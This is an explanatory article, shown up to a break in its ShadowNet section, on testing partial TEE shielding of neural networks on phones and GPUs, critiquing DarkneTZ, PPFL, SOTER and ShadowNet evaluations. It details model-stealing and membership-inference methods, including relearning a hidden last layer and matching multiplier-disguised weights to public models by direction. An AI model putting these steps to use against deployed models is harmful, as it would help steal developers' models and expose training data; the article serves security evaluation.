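# Measuring how much protection partial shielding gives a neural network

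## What partial shielding is and what a test of it measures

Partial shielding is a way of protecting a neural network that runs on a device its developer does not control, such as a customer's phone. The developer keeps some of the network's layers or weights inside secure hardware and leaves the rest on the ordinary processor, where they run fast but the device's owner can read them. Such designs began to appear around 2018, and researchers test them by attacking them. They act as the device's owner, take everything outside the secure hardware, and measure how good a copy of the network they can build from it and how much they can learn about the training data. The result depends heavily on what the researchers assume the attacker has at the start and on the baseline they compare it with.

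### Weights, and how people copy them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers *a* by a grid of numbers *A*, adds a second list *B*, and applies a fixed function *g*, often one that turns negative values into zero. The output, *g*(*Aa* + *B*), becomes the input of the next layer. The entries of *A* are called weights and those of *B* biases, though people usually call both "weights". Training sets both by comparing the network's answers on examples with the right ones and adjusting each number slightly to reduce the error.

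The layout of the layers, or architecture, is often public knowledge. The developer paid for the weights, through computing time and data collection. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model small enough to run on a good phone, has about eight billion weights. They take up 7.5 gigabytes at one byte each, according to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running such models securely on mobile devices.

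Anyone who has a neural network's architecture and weights has the model. A company can keep both private by running the model in its own data centre, but an app that works offline has to include them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, describes how attackers can get the weights by taking the app apart or by dumping the device's memory while the model runs. The standard file formats for mobile models make this easier because they put the structure, weights and often the list of labels in one file. Encrypting that file helps only until the app needs the model, because the processor computes with unencrypted numbers. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps left their models unprotected, and that the others encrypted the file but still let an attacker copy the weights from memory.

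### What a TEE does, and what it costs

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The device's owner cannot read the code and data inside it. Phones usually use Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. Intel's SGX sets aside a protected region, called an enclave, within a single program's memory. Intel's TDX and Arm's newer CCA protect a whole virtual machine. A TEE can also sign a statement of what code it is running, so a remote developer can check that it is the right software.

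Researchers who test partial shielding mostly assume that this isolation works. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), whose scale and definitions the field now largely uses, excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt it. So these tests measure what leaks through the split when the isolation works.

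The obvious design puts the whole network in the TEE. The objection to it is speed, and the figure that papers repeat is a slowdown of up to 50 times. It goes back to Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, who compared a network running entirely inside an Intel SGX enclave with the same network on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU). The GPU had at least 50 times the throughput. That is a comparison between two different chips. The enclave ran on a desktop processor, could use only 128 megabytes of protected memory before it had to start swapping data in and out, and gained nothing noticeable from running several threads at once. Most of the 50 is the price of losing the GPU. (Zhang and colleagues quote 50 times in their introduction and, when they convert computation into cost, about 30, citing *Slalom* both times.)

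Newer measurements on phone-class boards show a similar pattern with smaller numbers. Wu and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B on a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word). Computing the first token took 30.06 seconds on the processor in the secure world, about 15 times the 1.94 seconds it took in the normal world on the board's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for this arithmetic. Wang and colleagues measured 164 seconds for a 512-token prompt on the processor alone and found that the NPU made this stage 12.5 times faster. Memory is the other obstacle, because TrustZone can protect only a handful of regions, each physically contiguous. On Wu and colleagues' board, clearing eight contiguous gigabytes took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

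Where the TEE can use the accelerator, most of the penalty disappears. Wang and colleagues let the secure world borrow the NPU, and the first token then took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than in an unprotected run. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) reports an overhead of 22% or less for running whole models under Arm's CCA. The overhead can be lower still on servers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a throughput loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU in its confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 1–3% on the later B200 with careful configuration, but 30–40% with stock software.

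The case for splitting a network has therefore narrowed, but designers who want protection on hardware that people already own still have to decide which parts to shield. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *TEESlice* that consumer GPUs such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 have no confidential mode, and that in June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, against less than $2,000 for the consumer card. On the microcontrollers studied in *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), shielding a whole network is hardly an option, because secure memory amounts to tens of kilobytes and even compact networks need orders of magnitude more.

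Software developers have long made a similar split, keeping cryptographic keys in the TEE and the rest of the program outside. A key is small and easy to identify, but no single layer of a trained network is the secret, so designers have variously tried shielding the last layers, the first layers, a random selection of middle layers, or the individual weights with the largest values. Some also obfuscate the weights. The TEE scales, shuffles or adds noise to them before releasing them to the GPU, then undoes the effect on the results that come back.

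### The promise, and the two ends of the scale

An attacker can always learn something from a model that answers questions, even a fully shielded one, by collecting its answers and training on them. Partial shielding is meant to ensure that the exposed part, meaning the layers or weights outside the TEE, gives an attacker no more than the labels from a fully shielded model would. If that holds, the developer gets the security of full shielding at nearly the speed of running the model unshielded.

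To check it, researchers need to know how much an attacker can achieve with the labels alone. They measure this with the full-shielding baseline, which many papers call the black-box setting. In it, the whole network, called the victim model, runs in the TEE and returns only labels. In the no-shielding baseline, or white-box setting, the whole network is exposed and the attacker can copy it. A partial scheme gives protection somewhere between these two baselines, and a good one comes close to full shielding.

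The attack follows the same outline at every level of shielding. The attacker builds a substitute model (some papers say surrogate), a network of the same or a similar shape. He copies whatever weights he can read into the matching places and fills the gaps with other numbers. He then feeds inputs to the victim, records its outputs, and trains the substitute to reproduce them. If the victim is fully shielded, he has no weights to copy and relies on the outputs, while if nothing is shielded he can copy every weight and doesn't need to train.

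For the comparison to be sound, the attackers at each point must differ only in which part of the model is exposed. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the attacker of the fully shielded victim download the same public model as the other attackers. If one attacker also had less data or a worse starting point, the gap between the results would reflect that handicap as well as the shield.

### Four measures

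The measures predate partial shielding and come from work on cloud services, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trained a substitute model on labels produced by the victim model. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, did the same for large image classifiers without knowing the training data or the architecture, and estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service would cost as little as $30 in queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, then separated two aims that earlier papers had tended to conflate. A thief wants a copy that does the task well, while someone preparing a further attack wants one that behaves like the original, including its mistakes.

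Take *n* test inputs x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ. Write V(x) for the victim's label and S(x) for the substitute's.

Substitute accuracy = (number of inputs with S(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / *n*

Fidelity = (number of inputs with S(xᵢ) = V(xᵢ)) / *n*

Suppose the victim labels eight of ten test images correctly. The substitute agrees with the victim on nine of the ten, including both of the victim's mistakes, so its fidelity is 90%. The victim labeled the remaining image correctly, so the substitute is wrong on that one too. The substitute therefore gets seven images right, and its accuracy is 70%.

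A second substitute also gets eight images right, but its two errors fall on images that the victim labels correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, better than the first copy's, but its fidelity is only 60% because it disagrees with the victim on four images: the two it gets wrong and the two the victim gets wrong. A thief would prefer this copy, while an attacker studying the victim would prefer the first. A substitute's accuracy can differ from the victim's by at most the share of images on which the two disagree. If the victim's accuracy is 80% and the substitute's fidelity is 90%, the substitute's accuracy must lie between 70% and 90%.

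Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same labels from one victim, for a dataset of clothing images, and changed only the random elements of training. The models agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to cause errors, and 60.2% of random noise. Randomness in training therefore keeps an attacker who copies by training alone well below 100% fidelity, a limit that copying the weights avoids.

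The third measure deals with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. They are easy to make for a model whose weights the attacker can read, and those made on a copy often work on the original too. Suppose the attacker uses the substitute to alter *m* images that the victim labels correctly, producing x′₁ to x′ₘ.

Transfer rate = (number of altered images with V(x′ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ) / *m*

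Papers usually list this as attack success rate, or ASR. It is worth checking that the starting images are ones the victim classifies correctly, because otherwise its ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. The settings of the alteration are also worth checking. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allow no pixel value to move by more than 0.03 and let the attacker refine each image in seven steps. Designers of defences give this measure less attention than the threat deserves. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers and found that roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks but no defence paper addressed them, while half of the defences dealt with theft.

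Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in the victim's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, explain why this matters with the example of a hospital that trains a model on patients with a certain disease, where knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis. Their attack relies on models often behaving differently on examples they trained on, typically with more confidence. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on his own data, so he knows which records went into each. He uses their outputs to train a classifier that separates members from non-members, and then applies it to the victim. If the victim returns only labels, the attacker can't see its confidence, so in tests of partial shielding he uses his substitute's confidence instead.

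Let the tester pick *k* records, some from the training data and some not, and let the attacker guess "in" or "out" for each.

Membership-inference accuracy = (number of correct guesses) / *k*

The attacker's score means little unless we know what share of the tested records are members of the training set. If nine records in ten are members, an attacker who always answers "in" scores 90%. Zhang and colleagues use equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing scores 50%. Shokri and colleagues reported precision (the share of "in" guesses that are right) and recall (the share of members that the attacker finds).

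Zhang and colleagues' baselines show how far apart the ends of the scale are. These are their figures for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Measure | Full shielding | No shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy | 19.88% | 95.91% |
| Fidelity | 20.16% | 99.72% |
| Transfer rate | 9.12% | 100.00% |
| Membership-inference accuracy | 50.00% | 70.37% |

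The attacker's accuracy varies by dataset, both with full shielding and with none. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the same researchers sort into four classes, the attacker already reaches 45.41% accuracy with full shielding and reaches 90.78% with none. Their summary divides each attack's accuracy by the full-shielding figure, so the same complete theft of the model scores 4.8 on CIFAR-10 but only 2.0 on UTKFace. The no-shielding results are also somewhat noisy. A perfect copy would agree with the victim on every input, but the no-shielding fidelities in their tables range from 93.43% to 99.95%.

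### What a threat model has to fix

A threat model is the list of things a researcher assumes the attacker has and can do. Five of these assumptions affect the results enough that a test is hard to interpret if it leaves one out.

The attacker's data comes first because it affects how useful everything else is to him. He may have the victim's own training images without their labels, similar images from the same source, or unrelated pictures from the internet. Orekondy and colleagues got good copies using images unlike the victim's training data. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, a substitute trained only on 250 images labelled by a CIFAR-10 victim reached 53.35% accuracy. When the attacker also had the rest of the victim's training images, unlabelled, and used a training method that learns from such images, the same 250 labels gave 87.98%, more than ordinary training with 4,000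 labels.

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may have the victim model label. Zhang and colleagues set it below 1% of the size of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 means fewer than 500. A tight budget is natural for a cloud service, since the provider charges for each answer and can cut a customer off. On a phone, the attacker can query the model for free, so any limit has to come from the time each answer takes or from a counter inside the TEE. A test that assumes a small budget there should give a reason for it.

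The form of the output also matters. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five forms, from least to most useful to an attacker: the label alone, the label with its confidence score, the scores of the few likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw values from which the model computes the scores. Tests of partial shielding usually assume that the attacker sees only the label. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption with a survey of popular Android apps, in which all 24 entries showed users only a label. However, the survey covers fewer than 24 distinct apps, because three face-recognition apps account for seven of the entries, and a model may pass more to the rest of the phone than the app shows on screen.

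Knowing the victim's architecture tends to help an attacker less than expected. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker infer it, or find an equivalent, from the exposed layers and the model's outputs, and Orekondy and colleagues obtained working copies with a different architecture from the victim's. The architecture matters more when the attacker has weights to reuse, since copied layers have to fit the new network.

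Finally, the researcher has to say whether the attacker may download public models, which are trained networks that anyone can get. Developers usually start with a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. An attacker who finds the same public model can use its weights in his substitute wherever the real weights are hidden, and they will be close to the real ones.

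## DarkneTZ (2020): hiding one layer and testing for membership inference

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) built DarkneTZ, a partial-shielding system on Arm's TrustZone, and tested it against one attack, membership inference. They reported that hiding only the last layer made the attack no better than random guessing and added about 3% to processor time. If that held generally, hiding the last layer would protect a network the way hiding the key protects other software.

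### The split and its cost

DarkneTZ assumes an attacker who controls everything outside TrustZone, including the operating system. The attacker may own the phone or have infected it. The developer trains the model on its own servers and distributes it with the sensitive layers encrypted, so that only the trusted program inside the TEE can decrypt them.

The developer splits a network of *L* layers after layer *l*. Layers 1 to *l* run in the normal world. The output of layer *l*, a list of numbers called activations, goes into a buffer that both worlds can read. The trusted program reads the activations, runs layers *l* + 1 to *L* and returns the prediction. If the phone also fine-tunes the model on new data, the trusted program computes the error at the end of the network and passes it back so that the exposed layers can update too.

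Mo and colleagues hid the end of the network because earlier research had found that the first layers learn general features, such as colours, while the last layers learn task-specific features and keep more traces of individual training examples. They also had little secure memory. Their test board, a HiKey 960, had 16 mebibytes, of which the trusted program could use 14.

The 3% is the extra processor time for running the model with its last layer in TrustZone. When the researchers put as many layers in TrustZone as would fit, training took 10% more processor time, but a single run of the model took up to ten times as much. They attribute the increase for a single run largely to starting the trusted program and allocating its memory, which later runs don't have to repeat.

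It is unclear whether the 3% overhead includes hiding any weights. In the timing runs, the smallest shielded part consisted of the softmax, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities, and the error calculation, neither of which has weights. The next larger part added the last layer that has weights. If the 3% was measured on the smallest part, as the description suggests, it is the overhead of hiding only the confidence scores, and an attacker could still read every weight in the model.

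### An attack that reads gradients

The attack came from *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), which examined whether an attacker who can read a model's weights learns more about its training data than one who sees only its outputs. Reading the gradients helped the attacker, but reading the activations of the inner layers added almost nothing.

For an image whose membership he wants to know, the attacker runs the network forwards and records each layer's activations, the prediction and the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. He then runs the calculation backwards to get the gradient, which tells him, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training consists of shifting each weight *w* a small step η against its gradient, over and over:

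*w* ← *w* − η · ∂(loss)/∂*w*

By the end of training, the network's gradients for its training examples have been pushed close to zero, but training doesn't push down the gradients for images the network never saw. The attacker takes images whose membership he already knows and feeds their activations, loss and gradients into a second network, which learns to produce a single score for whether an image was in the training set. On hospital discharge records from Texas, Nasr and colleagues raised membership-inference accuracy from 63.0% with outputs alone to 68.3% with gradients. On an AlexNet, an older and simpler image classifier, the gain was under one percentage point.

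Mo and colleagues ran this attack on AlexNet, VGG-7 and the much deeper ResNet-110, using models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The attacker received 25,000 of the training images and 5,000 of the test images, knowing which were which, and trained a classifier on them. The researchers then tested it on 5,000 other training images and the remaining 5,000 test images. This setup favors the attacker, since few real attackers would already know half of the training set.

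### The result, and what 50% precision means

The researchers hid layers one by one, from the front of the network in some runs and from the back in others. Hiding the first layers barely changed the attacker's success. The attacker still had the prediction and the loss, and Nasr and colleagues had already reached 74.2% accuracy on AlexNet from the outputs alone. Hiding the last layer gave the results below.

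| Dataset and network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision, nothing hidden | Attack precision, last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
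| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Precision is the share of the attacker's "in" answers that are correct. Half of the tested images were members, so a precision of 50% is no better than guessing. An attacker who always answers "in" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, while one who flips a coin scores 50% on both.

An attack can have high precision and still find few members. An attacker who names only ten images and gets nine right has a precision of 90%, but he has found just nine of the 5,000 members. Mo and colleagues plotted a recall well below the precision. If their attack on the unprotected AlexNet had the 75.1% accuracy that Nasr and colleagues measured, a precision of 84.7% would imply that it found about 61% of the members.

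The Tiny ImageNet rows give little information about the defence. With nothing hidden, the attack was already close to random guessing, so shielding could lower its score by at most seven points.

### What the attacker did not try

DarkneTZ seriously tested its defence against membership inference, using the strongest attack published at the time and giving the attacker ample data. But the attacker did little to adapt once the last layer was hidden. Without that layer he could not compute the prediction or the loss, and without the loss he could not compute gradients when the phone was only running the model. He trained the same kind of classifier on whatever remained and did not try to replace what was missing.

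The scores near 50% probably understate the leak. Nasr and colleagues took their AlexNet from the same public collection of trained CIFAR-100 models. They inferred membership with 74.1% accuracy from the activations of its second-to-last layer alone, compared with 74.6% from its final output. DarkneTZ leaves that second-to-last layer exposed when it hides only the last one. The results may differ because Nasr and colleagues' classifier also received each image's true label, which Mo and colleagues do not list among their inputs.

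Another experiment is just as hard to reconcile with the older results. Precision was still about 50% when the TEE returned the probabilities of all 100 classes and all the other layers were exposed. The researchers normalised the scores before releasing them, but softmax probabilities are already normalised, and Nasr's team had reached 74.2% accuracy with such probabilities.

A much simpler attack, which guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly, also beats the reported figures. AlexNet correctly labels 97.0% of its CIFAR-100 training images and 43.9% of new ones, so with 5,000 of each, the attacker guesses "in" for 4,850 members and 2,195 non-members. That is a precision of 68.8%, and the attack uses only the labels that the phone has to return anyway. The same calculation gives 57.2% for VGG-7, 57.9% for ResNet-110, and 53.4% to 56.1% for the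 Tiny ImageNet models. All six precisions are higher than the white-box attacker achieved with the last layer hidden, even though that attacker had more information.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, treat this rule as the baseline for attacks that use only the model's predicted labels, and credit it to work from 2018. They improved on it by testing how far they could alter an image before its label changed, since training images tend to withstand larger changes. Their attacks matched those that use confidence scores. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, used the same property. Both papers appeared in July 2020, a month after the DarkneTZ conference, so Mo's team could not have used these attacks, but it could have tried the simple rule.

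The wider gap is that the researchers did not try to steal the model. They promise "reliable model privacy" in the abstract and say in the introduction that protection on such devices covers both the model and its training data, but they measured only the risk to the data. They did not report how accurate a copy an attacker could build, how closely it would match the original, or whether adversarial examples made on it would also fool the original. They also suggest, without testing this, that DarkneTZ would stop attacks that reconstruct training images from a model's outputs. Attacks that copy a model through its outputs had been available since at least 2016.

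### Why a missing last layer is easy to relearn

An attacker who wants the whole model needs only the hidden layer, and he can get it as follows.

1. He gives the phone an image and reads the activations on their way into the TEE. Call this list of *d* numbers *h*. It is exactly what goes into the hidden layer.

2. The hidden layer uses its weights and biases to compute one score for each class *c*: *s*(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *h* + *b*(*c*). The class with the highest score becomes the label. No other layer comes afterwards to complicate the relationship between *h* and the answer.

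3. If the TEE returns the probabilities of all classes, he can solve for the weights directly. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so each query gives him a linear equation for every such pair. With *d* + 1 suitable queries he has enough equations to recover every difference between the classes' weights, and the differences are all he needs to reproduce the answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an equation-solving attack of this kind on models with a logistic output layer.

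4. If the TEE returns only labels, each answer tells him that one class's score beat all the others. He collects pairs of *h* and label and fits the weights by logistic regression, a standard method that cannot get stuck in a poor solution, because its error has no false minimum to settle in.

An attacker who has to recover only the last layer has few parameters to fit. In a ResNet18 with ten classes, that layer takes 512 activations as input, so it has 10 × 513 = 5,130 unknown parameters, out of about 11 million in the network. Training has also shaped the exposed layers to arrange images so that the last layer can separate the classes with linear boundaries. A hidden layer in the middle of the network is harder to recover. The attacker sees its input, but its output passes through further layers before it becomes a label, so the attacker has to find the weights by trial and adjustment.

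The attacker in the DarkneTZ test could have replaced the hidden last layer without querying the phone. He already held 25,000 of the victim's training images, about 250 per class, and could have trained a new last layer on their true labels. That would have given him a complete network, so he could have computed a loss and gradients and run the original attack. Zhang and colleagues later tested an attacker who filled in the shielded part from a public model and retrained on the victim's labels. His copies of DarkneTZ-protected models were on average 3.92 times as accurate as those he built under full shielding.

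### The follow-up tests

Three of the DarkneTZ researchers extended the system to federated learning, in which many phones train one model together. Each phone trains on its own data and sends only its updated weights to a server, which averages them. In *PPFL* (2021), Mo, Haddadi and colleagues argued that shielding the last layers was not enough in this setting, because every phone sees successive versions of the model and can compare them. Their system trains the network one layer at a time inside the TEE and releases each layer except the last, only after that layer has finished training.

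They tested this against three attacks on AlexNet and VGG9, both trained on CIFAR-10. The first tries to reconstruct the training images from the gradients. On AlexNet, its reconstructions were close to the originals under ordinary federated learning, with a mean squared error of 0.017, but were noise when the gradients stayed inside the TEE, with an error of about 1.3. The second infers a private property of the training data. Its AUC, the chance that the attacker's classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.930 to about 0.5 on AlexNet. The third is membership inference, whose precision dropped from 87.4% to 50.6% on AlexNet and from 76.5% to 50.7% on VGG9.

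The first two results follow from the design, since those attacks need gradients or half-trained layers that the attacker never gets. The membership result has the same weakness as DarkneTZ's, because the attacker worked from the released layers and did not relearn the last one. The researchers again did not try to copy the model. They also tried freezing the early layers of a public model and training only the final layers in the TEE, so that the exposed weights would contain nothing private. They measured that version's accuracy and overhead but attacked only the networks trained from scratch.

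An independent team, Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2022), found that hiding one layer gave much less protection than DarkneTZ had reported. In *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, they extended the DarkneTZ code and ran a gradient-based membership attack on LeNet-5, a small five-layer network. Hiding the last layer reduced the attack's AUC only from 0.95 to 0.85, and hiding the last four reduced it to 0.80. An attack that infers a property of the training data, such as gender, had an AUC of 0.99 whichever single layer they hid, and still reached 0.85 with four of the five layers in the TEE. They simulated the shield by deleting the hidden layers' gradients from the attacker's data, so these figures too come from an attacker who did not try to fill in the missing information.

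## SOTER (2022) and ShadowNet (2023): testing with substitute models built without public weights

DarkneTZ left the weights of its exposed layers as trained and did not test whether the model could be copied. SOTER and ShadowNet disguise weights before sending them to the ordinary processor, and both tested the disguise by trying to steal the model. Both concluded that the exposed weights gave the attacker little or no help. But in both tests, the attacker filled the gaps in the copy with random numbers instead of a public model's weights.

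### SOTER's secret multipliers

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *SOTER*, combined an Intel SGX enclave with an ordinary Nvidia GPU. Their disguise relies on a property that most of a network's arithmetic has. If every weight of a layer *F* is multiplied by a number µ, the layer's output is multiplied by µ too, so dividing by µ restores the right answer:

*F*(*X*) = (1/µ) · (µ*F*)(*X*)

Shen and colleagues call this property associativity. It holds for every layer that simply multiplies its inputs by weights, including convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Convolution accounts for 93.5% of the computation in VGG19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights. Associativity also holds for ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, as long as µ is positive.

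Before the first prediction, the enclave draws a secret random number for each operation in the network. It always keeps the first two operations inside. It sends each later operation that has the property to the GPU with a probability of 80%, after multiplying all its weights by its secret number. During a prediction, the GPU runs these disguised operations, and the enclave divides each result it gets back by the secret numbers of all the operations the GPU has run since the last handover.

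SOTER is also designed to keep the multipliers secret. If the enclave divided out µ₁, applied ReLU and returned the result to the GPU undisguised, an attacker could find µ₁ by dividing a value the enclave received by the positive value it returned. SOTER therefore multiplies whatever leaves the enclave by another secret number, so the attacker sees only a combination of the two. The enclave also replaces the numbers from time to time.

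SOTER also checks that the GPU returns correct results, by mixing in test inputs whose answers are already stored in the enclave. In one experiment, it caught all 10,000 random tampering attempts. Across six models, running the whole network in the enclave took 1.21 to 4.29 times as long as running it under SOTER.

For secrecy, Shen and colleagues claim semantic security, a cryptographic standard. It requires that an attacker with limited computing power learn nothing significant about the original from the disguised version.

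### Three comparison systems and a stealing test

SOTER (2022) compares its system with three others. MLCapsule runs the entire network in the enclave, so it serves as the full-shielding baseline. AegisDNN and eNNclave expose part of the network.

*AegisDNN* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was designed to help networks in systems such as self-driving cars give correct answers on time, even when an attacker corrupts the computation, rather than to keep the networks secret. It shields the layers where corruption would do the most damage, as far as the deadline allows, and runs the rest on the GPU with undisguised weights. Testing it against model stealing therefore mainly shows how much an attacker gains from those weights. Its code was not public, so Shen's team wrote its own version.

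eNNclave gives up some accuracy in exchange for secrecy. Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, took a network that anyone can download, froze its early layers and trained only the last few on the private data. Those last layers run in the enclave. The exposed layers have never been updated on private data, so they cannot reveal any of it.

Accuracy falls because the frozen layers can't adapt to the new task. In recognising indoor scenes, it fell from 59.7% to 57.1% with one public network and from 62.9% to 60.1% with another. On product reviews it fell from 48.5% to 47.0%. Shen and colleagues measured losses of 1.1% to 5.5% on VGG19. Zhang and colleagues reported an average loss of 34%, but they trained and shielded only the last layer, while Schlögl and Böhme's image classifier had three trainable layers in the enclave.

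The stealing test used two victims, a VGG19 image classifier and a Transformer that translates text. For VGG19, the attacker's substitute was VGG13, a smaller, 13-layer network from the same family. The attacker trained it on synthetic inputs labelled by the victim, equal in number to 10% of the training set. That is a far larger share than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues later allowed, and it comes to about 60,000 queries if the training set is the 600,000-image dataset that Shen and colleagues describe. The attacker set "all unknown parameters" to random starting values drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training settled within 150 passes through the data for the image model and 13 for the translator.

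The attacker's copy did worst against MLCapsule. Against AegisDNN, it improved sharply as the researchers exposed more layers. Against SOTER, it scored about as well as against eNNclave, and Shen and colleagues concluded that SOTER's disguise protects the model sufficiently. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that SOTER's protection is comparable to full shielding.

The scores appear only in a graph whose accuracy axis starts at 50%, so even the copy of the fully shielded VGG19 seems to have labelled at least about half the images correctly. That is remarkably high for a network trained from random initial weights on synthetic images, when the real images fall into 1,000 classes. The axis ends at 80%, so the scores for complete protection and complete theft can differ by at most about 30 percentage points, and a moderate leak would look small.

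Shen and colleagues do not say whether a weight multiplied by a secret number counts as "unknown", which affects how to read SOTER's score. If it does, the attacker had no weights to copy from SOTER, so his score would have matched full shielding however weak the disguise was. If it does not, he copied in weights of the wrong size and trained from there, and the paper describes no attempt to work out the right size. His VGG13 copy also has six fewer layers of weights than VGG19, so some of the exposed layers had no counterpart in it. The rising curve for AegisDNN suggests that he did reuse weights he could read, but Shen and colleagues do not explain where he put them.

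The match with eNNclave is ambiguous for a similar reason. eNNclave's exposed weights are public, and a sensible attacker would load them into his copy. If the attacker in this test started from random numbers instead, eNNclave's score measures only how well an attacker does without weights he could have downloaded. The network under eNNclave was also less accurate than the one under SOTER.

### What a secret multiplier leaves visible

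Take a weight vector of three numbers, *w* = (2, −3, 6), and a secret multiplier µ = 5. The GPU receives

µ*w* = (10, −15, 30)

The attacker can't tell whether the original was (2, −3, 6), (1, −1.5, 3) or (20, −30, 60). But he can see that the second number is −1.5 times the first and the third is 3 times the first, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. Dividing each vector by its own length shows this exactly. The length of *w* is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and the length of µ*w* is 35, so

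*w* / 7 = µ*w* / 35 = (0.286, −0.429, 0.857)

The multiplier hides the vector's length and leaves its direction readable. New multipliers don't help, since every new version points the same way.

The direction is useful to an attacker who can compare it with vectors from a public model. Suppose the developer obtained *w* by fine-tuning a public model that had *p* = (2.1, −2.9, 5.9) in the same position. The angle between *p* and the exposed vector is about 1.2 degrees, while another vector from the public model, *q* = (−6, 2, 3), is at 90 degrees to the exposed one. The attacker can therefore tell that the exposed vector was derived from *p*, and the length of *p*, 6.9, is a good estimate of the missing length, 7.

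The same example contradicts the claim of semantic security, which requires that an attacker do no better than guess. An attacker asked whether (10, −15, 30) came from *w* or *q* could answer correctly every time.

In a real layer, the multiplier hides an even smaller share of the information. One of VGG19's larger convolutional layers has 512 filters of 4,608 weights each, or about 2.36 million in total, and SOTER disguises them all with one number. Often the attacker doesn't need that number. In a network of convolutional and ReLU layers without biases, multiplying a whole layer by a positive number multiplies all the final scores by the same number, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. SOTER uses this property to get correct answers from the GPU, but it also means that a copy with the disguised layer gives the same labels as one with the real layer. Biases complicate this because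 they don't scale with the input. Still, most of SOTER's protection has to come from the operations that stay in the enclave. Shen and colleagues count 18 linear operations in VGG19, of which four or five would stay inside on average.

Later attacks on language models use directions this way. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes one called ArrowMatch, in which the attacker first matches the exposed vectors to public ones by direction, then uses the victim's answers to fit their lengths.

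### ShadowNet's masks

ShadowNet adds two more layers of disguise. Sun, Sun and colleagues released *ShadowNet* as a preprint in 2020, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published it in 2023. The details and experiments here come from the preprint. ShadowNet runs on Arm's TrustZone, on the same HiKey 960 board as DarkneTZ. All the layers that multiply inputs by weights run in the normal world, and everything else, such as ReLU, runs in the TEE.

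For each filter *w*ᵢ in a convolutional layer, the TEE draws a secret number λᵢ and picks a mask *f*, a grid of random numbers of the same shape as the filter. The normal world receives

ŵᵢ = λᵢ*w*ᵢ + *f*

To undo this, the TEE needs the mask's output for the same input, which would be slow to compute inside the TEE. ShadowNet therefore sends the masks to the GPU, mixed in with the disguised filters, and the GPU computes outputs for all of them without distinguishing masks from filters. The TEE then subtracts the matching mask's output from each result and divides by λᵢ.

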